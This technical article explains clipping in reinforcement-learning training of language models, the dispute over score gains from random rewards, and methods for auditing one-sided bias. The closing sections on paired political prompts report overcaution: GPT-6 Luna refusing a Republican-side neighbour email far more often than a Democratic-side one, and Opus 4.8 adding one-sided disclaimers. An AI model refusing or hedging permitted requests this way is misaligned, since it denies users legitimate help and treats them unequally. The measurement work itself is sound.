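Petrenko and colleagues' version is called ADAPO. It records the model's entropy at the start and keeps the lower limit at 0.2. The upper limit starts at 0.28, and after each round of training

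$$\varepsilon_{\text{high}} \leftarrow \begin{cases}\min(1.05\,\varepsilon_{\text{high}},\ 0.32) & \text{if entropy is below its starting level,}\\ \max(0.95\,\varepsilon_{\text{high}},\ 0.20) & \text{if entropy is above it.}\end{cases}$$

ADAPO compares entropy with its fixed starting value, so it can detect small losses that build up from batch to batch. The correction grows with how long entropy stays on one side of the target, not with how far away it is. The upper limit starts at 0.28 and can move only as far as 0.32 or 0.20, which it reaches after just three rounds in one direction or seven in the other.

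With Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld, this was enough. At the best checkpoint, entropy was 2 percent below its starting level, compared with 40 percent above it under DAPO. With Qwen-3-32B, entropy still doubled under ADAPO, but it quadrupled under DAPO. The table compares the 32B results on AppWorld's standard test and on AIME 2024, with the average score of three runs and the change in entropy:

| Method | Upper limit | AppWorld | Entropy | AIME 2024 | Entropy |
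|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Never binds | 77 | −36% | 53 | +28% |
| GRPO | 0.2 | 67 | −57% | 51 | +40% |
| DAPO | 0.28 | 73 | +298% | 43 | +519% |
| ADAPO | 0.2 to 0.32 | 78 | +102% | 46 | +198% |

On AppWorld, ADAPO did better than both fixed settings and about as well as RLOO. On AIME, it did better than DAPO but worse than GRPO. The AIME scores are somewhat inflated for every method, because the team had no separate validation problems and picked each run's best checkpoint by its test score.

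Xi and colleagues' method, BAPO, controls how much of the training signal comes from rewarded tokens. Penalized tokens often dominate that signal, partly because models write longer answers to questions they get wrong. Before each update, BAPO sets the bounds on the ratio to 0.6 and 1.2. If rewarded tokens supply less than 40 percent of the signal, it raises the upper bound in steps of 0.05, up to 3.0, and the lower bound in steps of 0.02, up to 0.9. Raising the upper bound lets more rewarded tokens contribute to the update, and raising the lower bound excludes penalized tokens sooner. Both changes also tend to raise entropy.

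Before building BAPO, Xi and colleagues tested the upper and lower limits separately. Performance improved and entropy fell more slowly when they loosened the upper limit. Loosening the lower limit hurt performance and made entropy fall faster, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts.

With a 7B model, BAPO scored 70.8 on AIME 2024 and 62.5 on AIME 2025, compared with 69.2 and 59.2 for GRPO. With a 32B model, the scores were 87.1 and 80.0, compared with 84.6 and 78.8. BAPO's lead is at most one problem out of 30 in each case, and these results don't show how much scores would vary across repeated training runs. BAPO also did better than clip-higher when the team trained on answers from older versions of the model, where the ratios move further from 1 and fixed limits take effect more often.

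### When there is too much entropy

The AIME results above are a reason not to treat entropy as a goal. Under DAPO, the 32B model's entropy rose about sixfold, and its score was 8 points lower than under GRPO. A model whose choices are too random makes more mistakes, and a single mistake can make a long calculation fail.

*CE-GPPO* reports similar problems with a more traditional remedy, adding an entropy bonus to the training objective. Entropy still collapsed to about 0.06 when the bonus had a weight of 0.001, but at 0.003 it exploded and accuracy dropped substantially.

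The paper proposes a softer limit, in which tokens beyond the bounds still contribute to the update with a fixed weight instead of being ignored. The weights for the two sides can differ. The 7B model performed best with full weight for rewarded tokens and 0.75 for penalized ones, scoring 66.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 59.7 for clip-higher and 55.3 for GRPO. When the weight for penalized tokens was zero, entropy kept rising early in training, but accuracy did not clearly improve.

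Too little entropy can make it harder for a model to learn a new task. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on one task and then on another, from mathematics to AppWorld and the reverse. Models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned the second task poorly, while models that had kept their entropy went on exploring. A developer who measured accuracy only after the first task could easily have chosen a model that would do badly on the second.

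The best entropy level may also change during a run. *CE-GPPO* reports an experiment that kept entropy high for 585 steps and then raised the weight for penalized tokens from zero to 0.5. Entropy then fell slowly, and accuracy improved more than with the original setting. ADAPO's rule, which always steers entropy back toward its starting level, would have worked against that decline.

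## Can a clip teach a model anything? The random-reward dispute, 2025 to 2026

Random rewards contain no information about which of a model's answers are right. If training with them still makes the model better at mathematics, the improvement must come from the training rule, the model or the test. In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues) reported such an improvement, and researchers have disagreed about its cause since. One proposed cause is the limit on probability ratios, so the dispute is about whether a one-sided limit can produce what looks like learning.

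Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where it scored 49.4 percent before training. They then repeated the training with different rules for handing out rewards:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most frequent answer before training | 27.1 |
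| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Four of these rules could give the model some information, because even a wrong answer may be close to the right one, and the model has to produce an answer that the software can read to earn the reward. The coin toss gives it none, even though many of the rewarded answers happened to be right. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, and an equal share of the penalized answers were right, so the coin toss doesn't favor right answers over wrong ones.

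Random rewards produced gains of 15 to 20 points even when each answer had only a one in a thousand chance of a reward, or about one reward per batch of 1,024 answers. When no answer ever received a reward, every advantage was zero and the model didn't change.

### A habit of writing programs

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing a short Python program and then making up the program's output, because it cannot run code. Before training, it did this in 65 percent of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6 percent.

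If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the total score from 49.4 to 59.5 percent, so it explains about 10 of the 21.4 points. Other habits probably changed too. For example, the model tended to repeat itself, and Shao and colleagues found that rewarding it only for avoiding repetition also improved its scores.

To test the role of code without training the model, they made it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose to 64.4 percent. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

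Random rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo models in the study, and some of them got worse. This is what one would expect if the training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. Most of these models never wrote code, so they had no coding habit to strengthen. One version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, but it was right 21 percent of the time when it did and 40 percent when it didn't.

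### How a limit could favour likely answers

Without a limit, random rewards and penalties cancel on average. Suppose a token's probability has risen above the upper limit since the model wrote the batch. The token is as likely to have an advantage of +1 as −1, so the average push on it is zero. But the upper limit discards the push from the reward and keeps the one from the penalty, which leaves an average of −0.5. Below the lower limit the reverse happens, and the average is +0.5. In general, the limits add

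$$\mu\,\Bigl(E\bigl[\nabla r\,;\ r<1-\varepsilon\bigr]-E\bigl[\nabla r\,;\ r>1+\varepsilon\bigr]\Bigr)$$

to the average update. Here ∇r is the change to the network that raises the token's probability ratio r fastest, each average counts only tokens beyond the bound shown, and μ is the average of the positive part of the advantage, which is 0.5 in the example.

By itself, this formula describes a restoring force that pulls every token, likely or not, back toward the probability it had when the model wrote the batch. Shao and colleagues derive a bias toward likely tokens from the upper limit, which never binds for tokens that are already very likely. Because the limits can only push those tokens up but can push unlikely ones either way, Shao and colleagues infer that likely tokens gain at the expense of unlikely ones.

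In their runs, the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers rose with the limits and stayed roughly constant without them. Park and colleagues' matched test also showed that the upper limit narrows a model's choices. Greater confidence improves accuracy only if the model's likely answers are better than its unlikely ones, as they were for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it wrote code.

Shao and colleagues called this a hypothesis in the first version of their paper and left the exact mechanism for later work. In the February 2026 version, they present the clipping bias as their explanation.

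### Removing the limit

Shao and colleagues removed the effect of the limits in three ways. They deleted the limits from the training rule, enlarged each update to use all 1,024 answers, or collected only 128 answers at a time. The last two methods leave a single update per batch, so the limits cannot take effect. Runs with the limits improved consistently, while runs where the limits had no effect showed no meaningful improvement on average.

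The single-update runs are hard to compare with ordinary runs, which made eight updates per batch. After 200 batches, a single-update run had made 200 updates and an ordinary run had made 1,600. With an eighth as many updates, a random walk spreads about a third as far, and a steady push moves the model an eighth as far. So the accuracy of the single-update runs might have stayed flat just because they made too few updates.

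One longer comparison makes this less likely. With the limits, the model improved significantly within 50 batches, or 400 updates. Without them, it still hadn't reproduced the gain after 650 batches, which meant 650 updates even in the runs that made only one update per batch.

Removing the limits from the training rule left the number of updates the same but made the results extremely erratic. Some of these runs reached high accuracy, which weakens the clipping explanation because it means a model can reach high accuracy without a limit.

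### Problems the model had seen before

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had memorized the test. They showed it the first 60 percent of each problem and let it continue. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
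| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given only part of each question. It correctly answered 2 percent of truncated problems from LiveMathBench, which came out after the model.

The random-reward gains follow the same pattern. In Shao and colleagues' runs, training with coin-toss rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. AIME has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

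Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new multi-step arithmetic problems involving fractions, squares and products. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. The researchers concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory, because if they had come from general mathematical strength, random rewards should have improved the model on the new problems too.

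The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The new problems are more recent than those in MATH-500, but they are also of a different kind. They give the calculation and require the result, often to many decimal places. A habit such as setting up a program may help a model find a method for a word problem, but it can't help much when the problem already gives the method and the program never runs. The experiment shows that the gain doesn't extend to long calculations, but that could happen with or without memorization.

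The memorization and clipping explanations can also both be true. If a model has memorized a correct solution, that solution is among its likely answers, and clipping would make the model give it more often by favouring likely answers.

### A low starting score

Some of the 21.4-point gain may reflect a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, considerably lowers the scores of the Qwen base models. They think much of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to the template until it does as well as it did without one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several papers that report gains from reinforcement learning, including the one that reported this gain.

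In an appendix, Shao and colleagues report putting a paragraph of Latin placeholder text, the kind designers use to fill a page, in front of each problem. This raised the untrained model's score from 49.4 to 68.8 percent. Training with random rewards and the normal prompt had raised it to 70.8 percent, so the meaningless text improved the score nearly as much as the training did.

If unrelated disturbances tend to raise a model's score, random changes to its parameters may also raise it more often than they lower it. Random rewards could then improve accuracy on average even if the training rule had no bias.

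### The objection that the gains are artifacts

In a 2025 blog post, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues argued that random rewards should not teach a model to reason, and that a training method is faulty if it changes accuracy under random rewards. They compared four methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which aim to follow the average effect of the reward without distortion, but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, which use clipping. One GRPO run improved and another, with a different random seed, got worse.

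They also tried a problem without language, in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options that give the same average reward. A standard method without clipping favored neither option, but GRPO drifted toward whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start.

The blog post criticizes the claim that random rewards improve reasoning, but the two-option result supports part of the mechanism Shao and colleagues proposed. It shows a bias toward likely choices in a setting with nothing to memorize and no prompt to misread. Oertell and colleagues blame shortcuts in the algorithms, including clipping and the way GRPO rescales rewards within a group. When rewards are fair coin tosses, rescaling leaves the average advantage at zero, so clipping is the more plausible cause of the two.

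Their language-model runs are less informative about the size of the gains. They capped answers at 1,024 tokens, trained on different problems, and used a fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Two runs also can't establish the average effect if one goes up and the other goes down.

### The limit seldom binds

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reused Shao and colleagues' settings, changing little except the prompt, and measured how often the limits applied. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the limits typically applied to about 0.1 percent of tokens and never to more than 0.2 percent.

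They then calculated how much the upper limit can matter by splitting the score that training tries to increase into the raw score, without a limit, and the correction that the upper limit makes to it. For answers of 4,096 tokens and a limit that binds on 0.1 percent of them, they proved that the raw score is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction in absolute value. They concluded that this correction, the clipping bias, is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal.

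A ratio of 17 would settle the matter for a single update. Over a whole run, it also matters whether the two parts cancel. With random rewards the raw part pushes the model one way as often as the other. As in the capped walk, its total then grows only with the square root of the number of updates, and a correction that always pushes the same way can overtake it. Taking the correction in one update as the unit, and assuming that the ratio applies to the pushes on the model, the totals are:

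| Updates | Raw part, typical total | Correction, if always in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1 |
| 100 | 172 | 100 |
| 294 | 294 | 294 |
| 2,400 | 840 | 2,400 |

The correction becomes as large as the raw part after about 300 updates, or 37 batches at eight updates each. The last row corresponds to the 300 batches in Shao and colleagues' main runs, when the correction would be almost three times as large as the raw part.

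The table assumes that the correction never cancels. If nine tenths of it did, the rest would need about 29,000 updates to catch up. Chen and colleagues also prove only that the ratio is at least 17. If it were 100, even a perfectly consistent correction would need 10,000 updates. So the correction's small size per update doesn't rule out clipping as the cause of the gains, but the accumulation argument doesn't show that clipping caused them.

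The figure of 17 is even less reassuring because it applies to a single answer, while each update averages 128. Raw parts from different answers already partly cancel within one update, so the crossover comes earlier.

Second, the calculation compares scores, but a model's update depends on how the score changes as the model changes. Suppose a rewarded token has a ratio of 1.21 and the limit is 1.2. The limit reduces the token's score by 0.01, which is less than 1 percent, but removes its entire effect on the update. Comparing effects on the update could give a figure higher or lower than 17.

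Park and colleagues' matched test is direct evidence that the upper limit pushes entropy in one direction on average. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for accuracy.

### Gains without the limit

Chen and colleagues' training runs are stronger evidence than their ratio that clipping was not the main cause of the gains. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without the limits and sometimes declined with them. When the team tightened the limits from 20 percent to 15 and 10 percent, some runs still failed, and those that succeeded ended near 70 percent accuracy at every setting. If clipping were the main cause, the gains should have grown as the limits tightened and disappeared without them.

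Entropy fell in runs with the limits and rose in runs without them, yet accuracy could improve in both. On a harder training set, accuracy sometimes got worse while entropy fell. So lower entropy is neither necessary for the accuracy gain nor enough to produce it.

These runs show that a model can improve under random rewards without clipping. Clipping could still contribute when it is present, because two causes can produce the same result. The average effect without clipping is still in dispute. Shao and colleagues saw no meaningful average gain, while Chen and colleagues often saw one. Both found that individual runs could reach high accuracy.

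A few runs can easily be misleading. Suppose the share of answers with code starts at 65 percent and wanders without bias until it reaches either 0 or 100 percent. Its average across runs can't change, so it ends at 100 percent in 65 of every 100 runs and at 0 in the other 35. With the accuracies given earlier, the score rises to 60.9 percent in most runs and falls to 28.0 in the rest, while the average stays at 49.4. A team that made six runs would have a nearly two in three chance of seeing at least four improve.

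Real runs are more complicated, and this example can't produce scores near 70 percent. But it shows how most runs can improve even when training has no effect on average.

### Are stronger models luckier?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to a model that is already good. Suppose it writes G answers to a question and n of them are right. Under correct rewards, the right answers would together receive a certain amount of advantage. Chen and colleagues call the part of it that they lose under random rewards the damage, and show that the average damage, before GRPO rescales the rewards, is

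$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}.$$

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. It also varies less between groups when 14 are right, which may be why accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models.

This explains steadier training better than it explains improvement. Correct rewards would give the right answers a total advantage of exactly n(G − n)/G, and the average damage equals that total, so random rewards give them no net advantage on average, however good the model is. A strong model loses less, but nothing in the formula would make it improve. The formula also gives the same damage for 2 right answers out of 16 as for 14. Chen and colleagues distinguish these cases by which kind of error causes the damage, and in a strong model less of it comes from rewarding wrong answers.

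Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's strength matters. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than the 7B model. A version of Llama 8B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers improved both with and without the limits. Without them, it went from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but its updates grew out of control around step 150. In training on harder problems from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, while the stronger QwQ-32B and the same Llama model improved.

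They take this as evidence that the effect is not specific to Qwen models or to memorized tests. The Llama result supports the point about Qwen, since ordinary Llama models had not benefited. QwQ is weaker evidence because it comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. The paper is inconsistent about memorization. It describes the Llama model's base and teacher as contaminated with MATH-500 in one place, but says in another that nobody has reported contamination in the Llama family.

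### The same answers for two models

A model's strength affects both the answers it writes and what it learns from them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after the developers had switched to higher-quality, more task-focused data. Each version wrote a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems. They then assigned random rewards to the answers and trained each version on each set, with 16 runs per combination and 500 updates per run.

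| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each pair of rows, both versions received the same answers and rewards, so both were rewarded by chance for the same wrong answers. The damage that Chen and colleagues calculate was the same for both, so the later version's larger gain must have come from something about the starting model.

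One run accounts for most of the average gain in the second row. It gained 66.5 points to reach 80.0 percent, which contributes 4.2 points to the 16-run average of 4.5. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The result in the fourth row doesn't depend on one lucky run, because the average would still be 11.7 without the best run.

Because the problems were new, the models can't have memorized them. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues removed the problems and trained an even later version on strings of random tokens. When they included an instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The model had no problem to recall in either case, but the instruction was apparently enough to make it produce something like a mathematical answer, which training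 could then strengthen.

Mao and colleagues also trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at many points in its development. Neither correct nor random rewards helped the early versions. At the end of general training, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. In the first version after the change of data, random rewards added 26.8 points, because four of the eight runs reached between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. A similar pattern appeared when they trained the models on worked solutions with the numbers hidden. That method doesn't use rewards or limits on probability ratios, so the pattern isn't specific to clipping.

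The gains did not last as OLMo-2's training continued. Across twelve versions after the change of data, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. A developer who tested a single version could have found that random rewards help a lot, do nothing, or cause serious harm.

Mao and colleagues use "reachability" to mean how much a model can improve with further training under given conditions. The term describes what they measured but doesn't explain why one version can improve and another can't. They acknowledge that the model might only be learning to produce its existing solutions more reliably. Because they varied the model rather than the clipping limits, the comparison can't show how much clipping adds.

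### What would decide it

Researchers now broadly agree that random rewards can greatly raise some models' test scores, and that the model must already have the ability involved. They also agree that results on a single model family or an old test are unreliable. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, still treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. The experiments with new problems and without clipping make it unlikely that either memorization or clipping explains every case. How much clipping contributes to the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B remains unknown.

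A direct test could use Mao and colleagues' fixed answers in pairs of training runs. In one run, a coin toss decides which answers earn a reward. In the other, the same answers earn the opposite rewards, so every advantage changes sign. Averaging the two runs would largely cancel pushes that depend only on luck and leave any push that always goes the same way.

They would run each pair once with the limits and once without, using the same number of updates and measuring ratios from the start of each batch, as in ordinary training. The test problems should be newer than the model, and the prompt should be the one that gives the untrained model its best score. If clipping teaches the model anything useful, the runs with the limits should score higher on average, and their lead should at first grow roughly in proportion to the number of updates.

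The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. If final scores typically vary by 10 points between runs, an ordinary comparison would need about 63 runs with the limits and 63 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Shao and colleagues' runs each took about a day on eight GPUs, so 126 of them would take roughly 24,000 GPU-hours. Pairing opposite coin tosses should reduce the number of runs, but the size of the reduction depends on how much of the random variation still cancels after the two models diverge.

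## How to test a system for a one-sided bias

Reversing every coin toss and switching off the limits would help settle the random-reward dispute, and both steps also work on other systems with limits. An auditor can also log what each limit removes and compare the system with an early version of itself. Each method misses some kinds of bias, so a good audit combines several.

### Logging amounts as well as counts

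To apply the clipping identity to a real system, an auditor lists every limit and, each time one binds, records the value before and after clipping.

Many training programs report how often a limit binds, but counts alone can give the wrong direction for the bias. Suppose a lower limit binds on 4 percent of steps and raises the value by 0.5 each time, while an upper limit binds on 1 percent and lowers it by 5. The lower limit raises the average by 0.02 per step and the upper limit reduces it by 0.05. Together they lower the average by 0.03 per step, even though the lower limit binds four times as often.

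A combined error rate can also hide the direction of a bias. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 99.8 percent of the time, which is about one error in 600, but this figure doesn't show whether the model helped with a harmful request or refused a legitimate one. Anthropic later reported the two types of error separately for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 without the additional safeguards. It handled 99.67 percent of the harmful requests safely and refused none of the legitimate ones. Even with no refusals in 300 attempts, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 1 percent.

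A log covers only the limits that someone thought to list. Nobody would have listed the rounding that made GPT-2's training collapse. A log also misses limits that people avoid reaching. At the tire plant, a record of rate cuts would have been empty for as long as the workers held back their output.

### Inputs with no direction

Companies that run online experiments sometimes run A/A tests, which give two random groups of users the same version of a product. Since the groups get the same thing, only about 5 percent of these tests should show a significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. In 1,000 tests, that means about 50 false alarms, give or take 7. If there are 90, something is wrong with how the company assigns users or calculates the results.

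An auditor can test a limit by feeding the system inputs that average zero and checking whether it moves anyway. Park and colleagues did this with random rewards.

Test inputs need to have the same distribution shape as real ones. If an auditor tests the gambler's clip from −1 to 1 with symmetric noise, the average stays at zero, although the same clip lowers the average by 0.8 per play with the real payoffs. Recording real inputs and subtracting their average works better, because this removes the direction but keeps the rare large values. Randomly flipping each input's sign would also remove the direction, but it would make the inputs symmetric and hide the bias.

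Some measurements change even when no limit is one-sided. Suppose a policy chooses between two options with equal probability, and a random update is equally likely to change the probability of the first option to 0.4 or 0.6. The average probability is still 0.5, but entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 in both cases. A fall in entropy under random rewards therefore doesn't prove that the limits caused it, and the auditor needs to compare the result with a run without limits.

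### Mirrored inputs

Researchers study hiring discrimination by sending employers pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If employers respond differently, the name must be the reason. An auditor can similarly test a limit with pairs of opposite numbers, whose outputs should add up to zero. With bounds at −1 and +2, an input of 3 becomes 2 and an input of −3 becomes −1. The outputs add up to 1, so the limit favours the upper side.

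A mirror test checks for uneven settings, so it doesn't detect a bias that comes from uneven inputs. The gambler's clip passes the test because it turns 9 into 1 and −9 into −1. It is still biased in practice because the gambler has wins of 9 but no losses of 9.

### Switching off one limit at a time

An auditor can test a limit by ablation, the machine-learning term for removing one part of a system. The auditor saves the system's state, makes copies, changes one limit in each, and runs them all on the same data with the same random numbers. Most of the random variation then affects every copy equally and cancels in the comparison.

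Here is what four tests show for two kinds of bias:

| Test | Bounds −1 and +2, bell-shaped noise | Bounds −1 and +1, gambler's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Log the amounts removed | +0.075 per step | −0.8 per step |
| Feed in even noise | +0.075 per step | No bias |
| Mirror the inputs | Uneven | Even |
| Switch the limits off and compare | +0.075 per step | −0.8 per step |

An auditor who switches off only one limit at a time can miss a bias when two limits have the same effect. If a system has two caps of +1 on the same quantity, removing either one changes nothing because the other still applies. The auditor also has to remove both at once, which is why Park and colleagues' matched test used four copies of the model.

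A short comparison may miss effects that take time to build up. In a long one, the copies drift apart, chance effects no longer cancel out, and a system without its limits may become unstable. Some limits are too important to switch off in a live product. A company can instead keep its safety filter in force while a second, looser filter records what it would have let through.

### A control group that stays behind

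Online companies sometimes keep a small share of users on an old version of a product for months while everyone else gets the updates. This long-term control group is a fixed reference, like the original version in the medical software simulations by Feng and colleagues.

Suppose every release of an app reduces average monthly visits per user by 0.05, and visits vary between users with a standard deviation of 10. The company tests each release by comparing 100,000 users who have it with 100,000 who don't. The random error of that comparison is about 0.045 visits, so each test has only a 20 percent chance of detecting the loss. After ten releases the total loss is 0.5 visits. If another 100,000 users still have the original version, the company will almost certainly detect this loss by comparing them with users of the latest release, because the difference is 11 times the random error.

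Long comparisons also reveal changes in how people behave. In 2015 Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, three researchers at Google, described experiments in which groups of users saw different advertisements for a long period and then all saw the same ones. Any difference that remained between the groups had to come from what the users had learned. Users had learned from low-quality advertisements to ignore advertisements in general, an effect that would not show up in a short experiment. Google used this research when it halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search.

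A control group that stays on the old version shows only the net effect of all the changes, so a gain from one feature can hide a loss from another. The group also becomes less representative over time, because people who dislike the old version may leave. And if the updates are mostly good, the company is withholding them from the people in the group.

### How much data an audit needs

Finding an average shift of δ in steps that scatter with a standard deviation of σ takes about

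$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent steps. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift. For a bias of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, n is about 8,700. Halving the bias would quadruple that number.

An auditor who logs what the limits remove needs less data. In the example with the two limits, the amount removed is zero on 95 percent of steps, so its standard deviation is only 0.51, and about 2,300 steps are enough. The auditor also doesn't have to know where the system would have gone without the limits. Someone who just watches the system move can attribute a shift of −0.03 to the limits only if the average would otherwise have been zero.

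Logging loses this advantage when the cuts are rare and very large. If the upper limit binds on one step in a thousand and cuts 50 each time, the average bias is the same, but measuring it from the log would take about 22,000 steps.

Comparing two separate runs, one with limits and one without, takes far more steps, about 17,400 in each, because each run adds its own random variation. If the two copies of the system start every step from the same state and use the same random numbers, they differ only by what the limits remove, and the number of steps needed falls back to 2,300.

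All these figures assume independent steps. If the correlation between steps is 0.5 for neighbors and halves with each further step of separation, the figure of 8,700 steps rises to about 26,000.

### Checking more than once

An auditor who checks the results every week and stops as soon as they look significant will raise too many false alarms. With one check at the 5 percent level, the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent. With five evenly spaced checks it is 14 percent, and with twenty it is 25 percent. An auditor who never stopped checking would eventually get a significant result even from an unbiased system. Testing many limits causes the same problem. If twenty unbiased limits are each tested once at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear biased.

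One solution is to set the number of checks in advance and use a stricter significance level for each. With ten checks, a level of about 1.1 percent at each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent.

A sequential test allows any number of checks. It works like a bet against the claim that the system is fair. The auditor starts with one unit of money and, after steps x₁ to xₙ with a standard deviation of 1, has

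$$W_n=\exp\left(\delta\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{n\,\delta^2}{2}\right).$$

If the steps follow a bell curve with no bias, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40. The auditor can make one bet that δ is −0.03 and another that it is +0.03, and report a bias when the money from either bet reaches 40 units. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5 percent, however often the auditor checks the results.

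If the true bias is −0.03, the test takes about 8,200 steps on average. If it is −0.06, about 2,700 are enough. If it is −0.015, the auditor's winnings don't tend to grow, and the test can take extremely long. The auditor therefore has to choose in advance the smallest bias worth finding.

### Paired political prompts

The largest published mirror tests of language models concern politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as for an essay defending Democratic or Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views.

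Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness on this measure, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama were tested with their developers' usual standing instructions, while Gemini and GPT-5 had none. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the result.

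The score measures how often a model treats two sides unequally, but not which side it favours. If a score of 95 percent means that about 68 pairs are uneven, the model could favour the left in all 68, which would be a one-sided bias, or in 34, which would not. Recording the direction of each uneven pair would usually distinguish the two cases, because if the pairs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 43 to 25 would happen by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

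A model can also have a high average score and still do badly on one kind of request. If the test's nine task types are equally common, a model could be uneven on 45 percent of persuasive essays, even on everything else, and still score 95. Opus 4.8 seems to have had a milder form of this problem. When Anthropic compared it with Opus 5, the newer model improved mostly on prompts that ask for advocacy, where Opus 4.8 had more often treated one side more fully or added disclaimers to only one.

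The result also depends on the grader. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar task agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted an answer that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Graders that agree can also miss the same bias, especially when a developer's own model grades other models from that developer.

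Even-handedness scores have risen since. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Without standing instructions, Mythos 5 scored 94.9 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent, which reduced the number of uneven pairs from about 69 to about 23. Mythos 5.1 also refused less often than Mythos 5 (2.1 percent compared with 5.1 percent), so its higher score didn't come from refusing both sides.

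The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from a site run by AI, reports an even-handedness score of 99 percent for Anthropic's three 5.5 models in October. The site also ran its own test of 36 prompt pairs, in which two judge models rated Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent. Repeating a single pair can give more information about that pair. GPT-6 Luna refused to write an email to a neighbour from the Republican side in 7 of 10 attempts and from the Democratic side in 1 of 10, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

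Anthropic's stereotype test records the direction of a model's errors, with a positive score if they lean toward social stereotypes and a negative score if they lean away from them. On questions that included enough information to answer them, Sonnet 5 scored +1.77 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored −0.91 percent. The negative score means that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more reluctant to give the correct answer when that answer confirmed a stereotype. Sonnet 5 had scored +1.93 percent in July, before Anthropic updated its testing software. Anthropic retests its older models after such updates, which keeps changes in the test from being mistaken for changes in the models.

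### Five versions of each question

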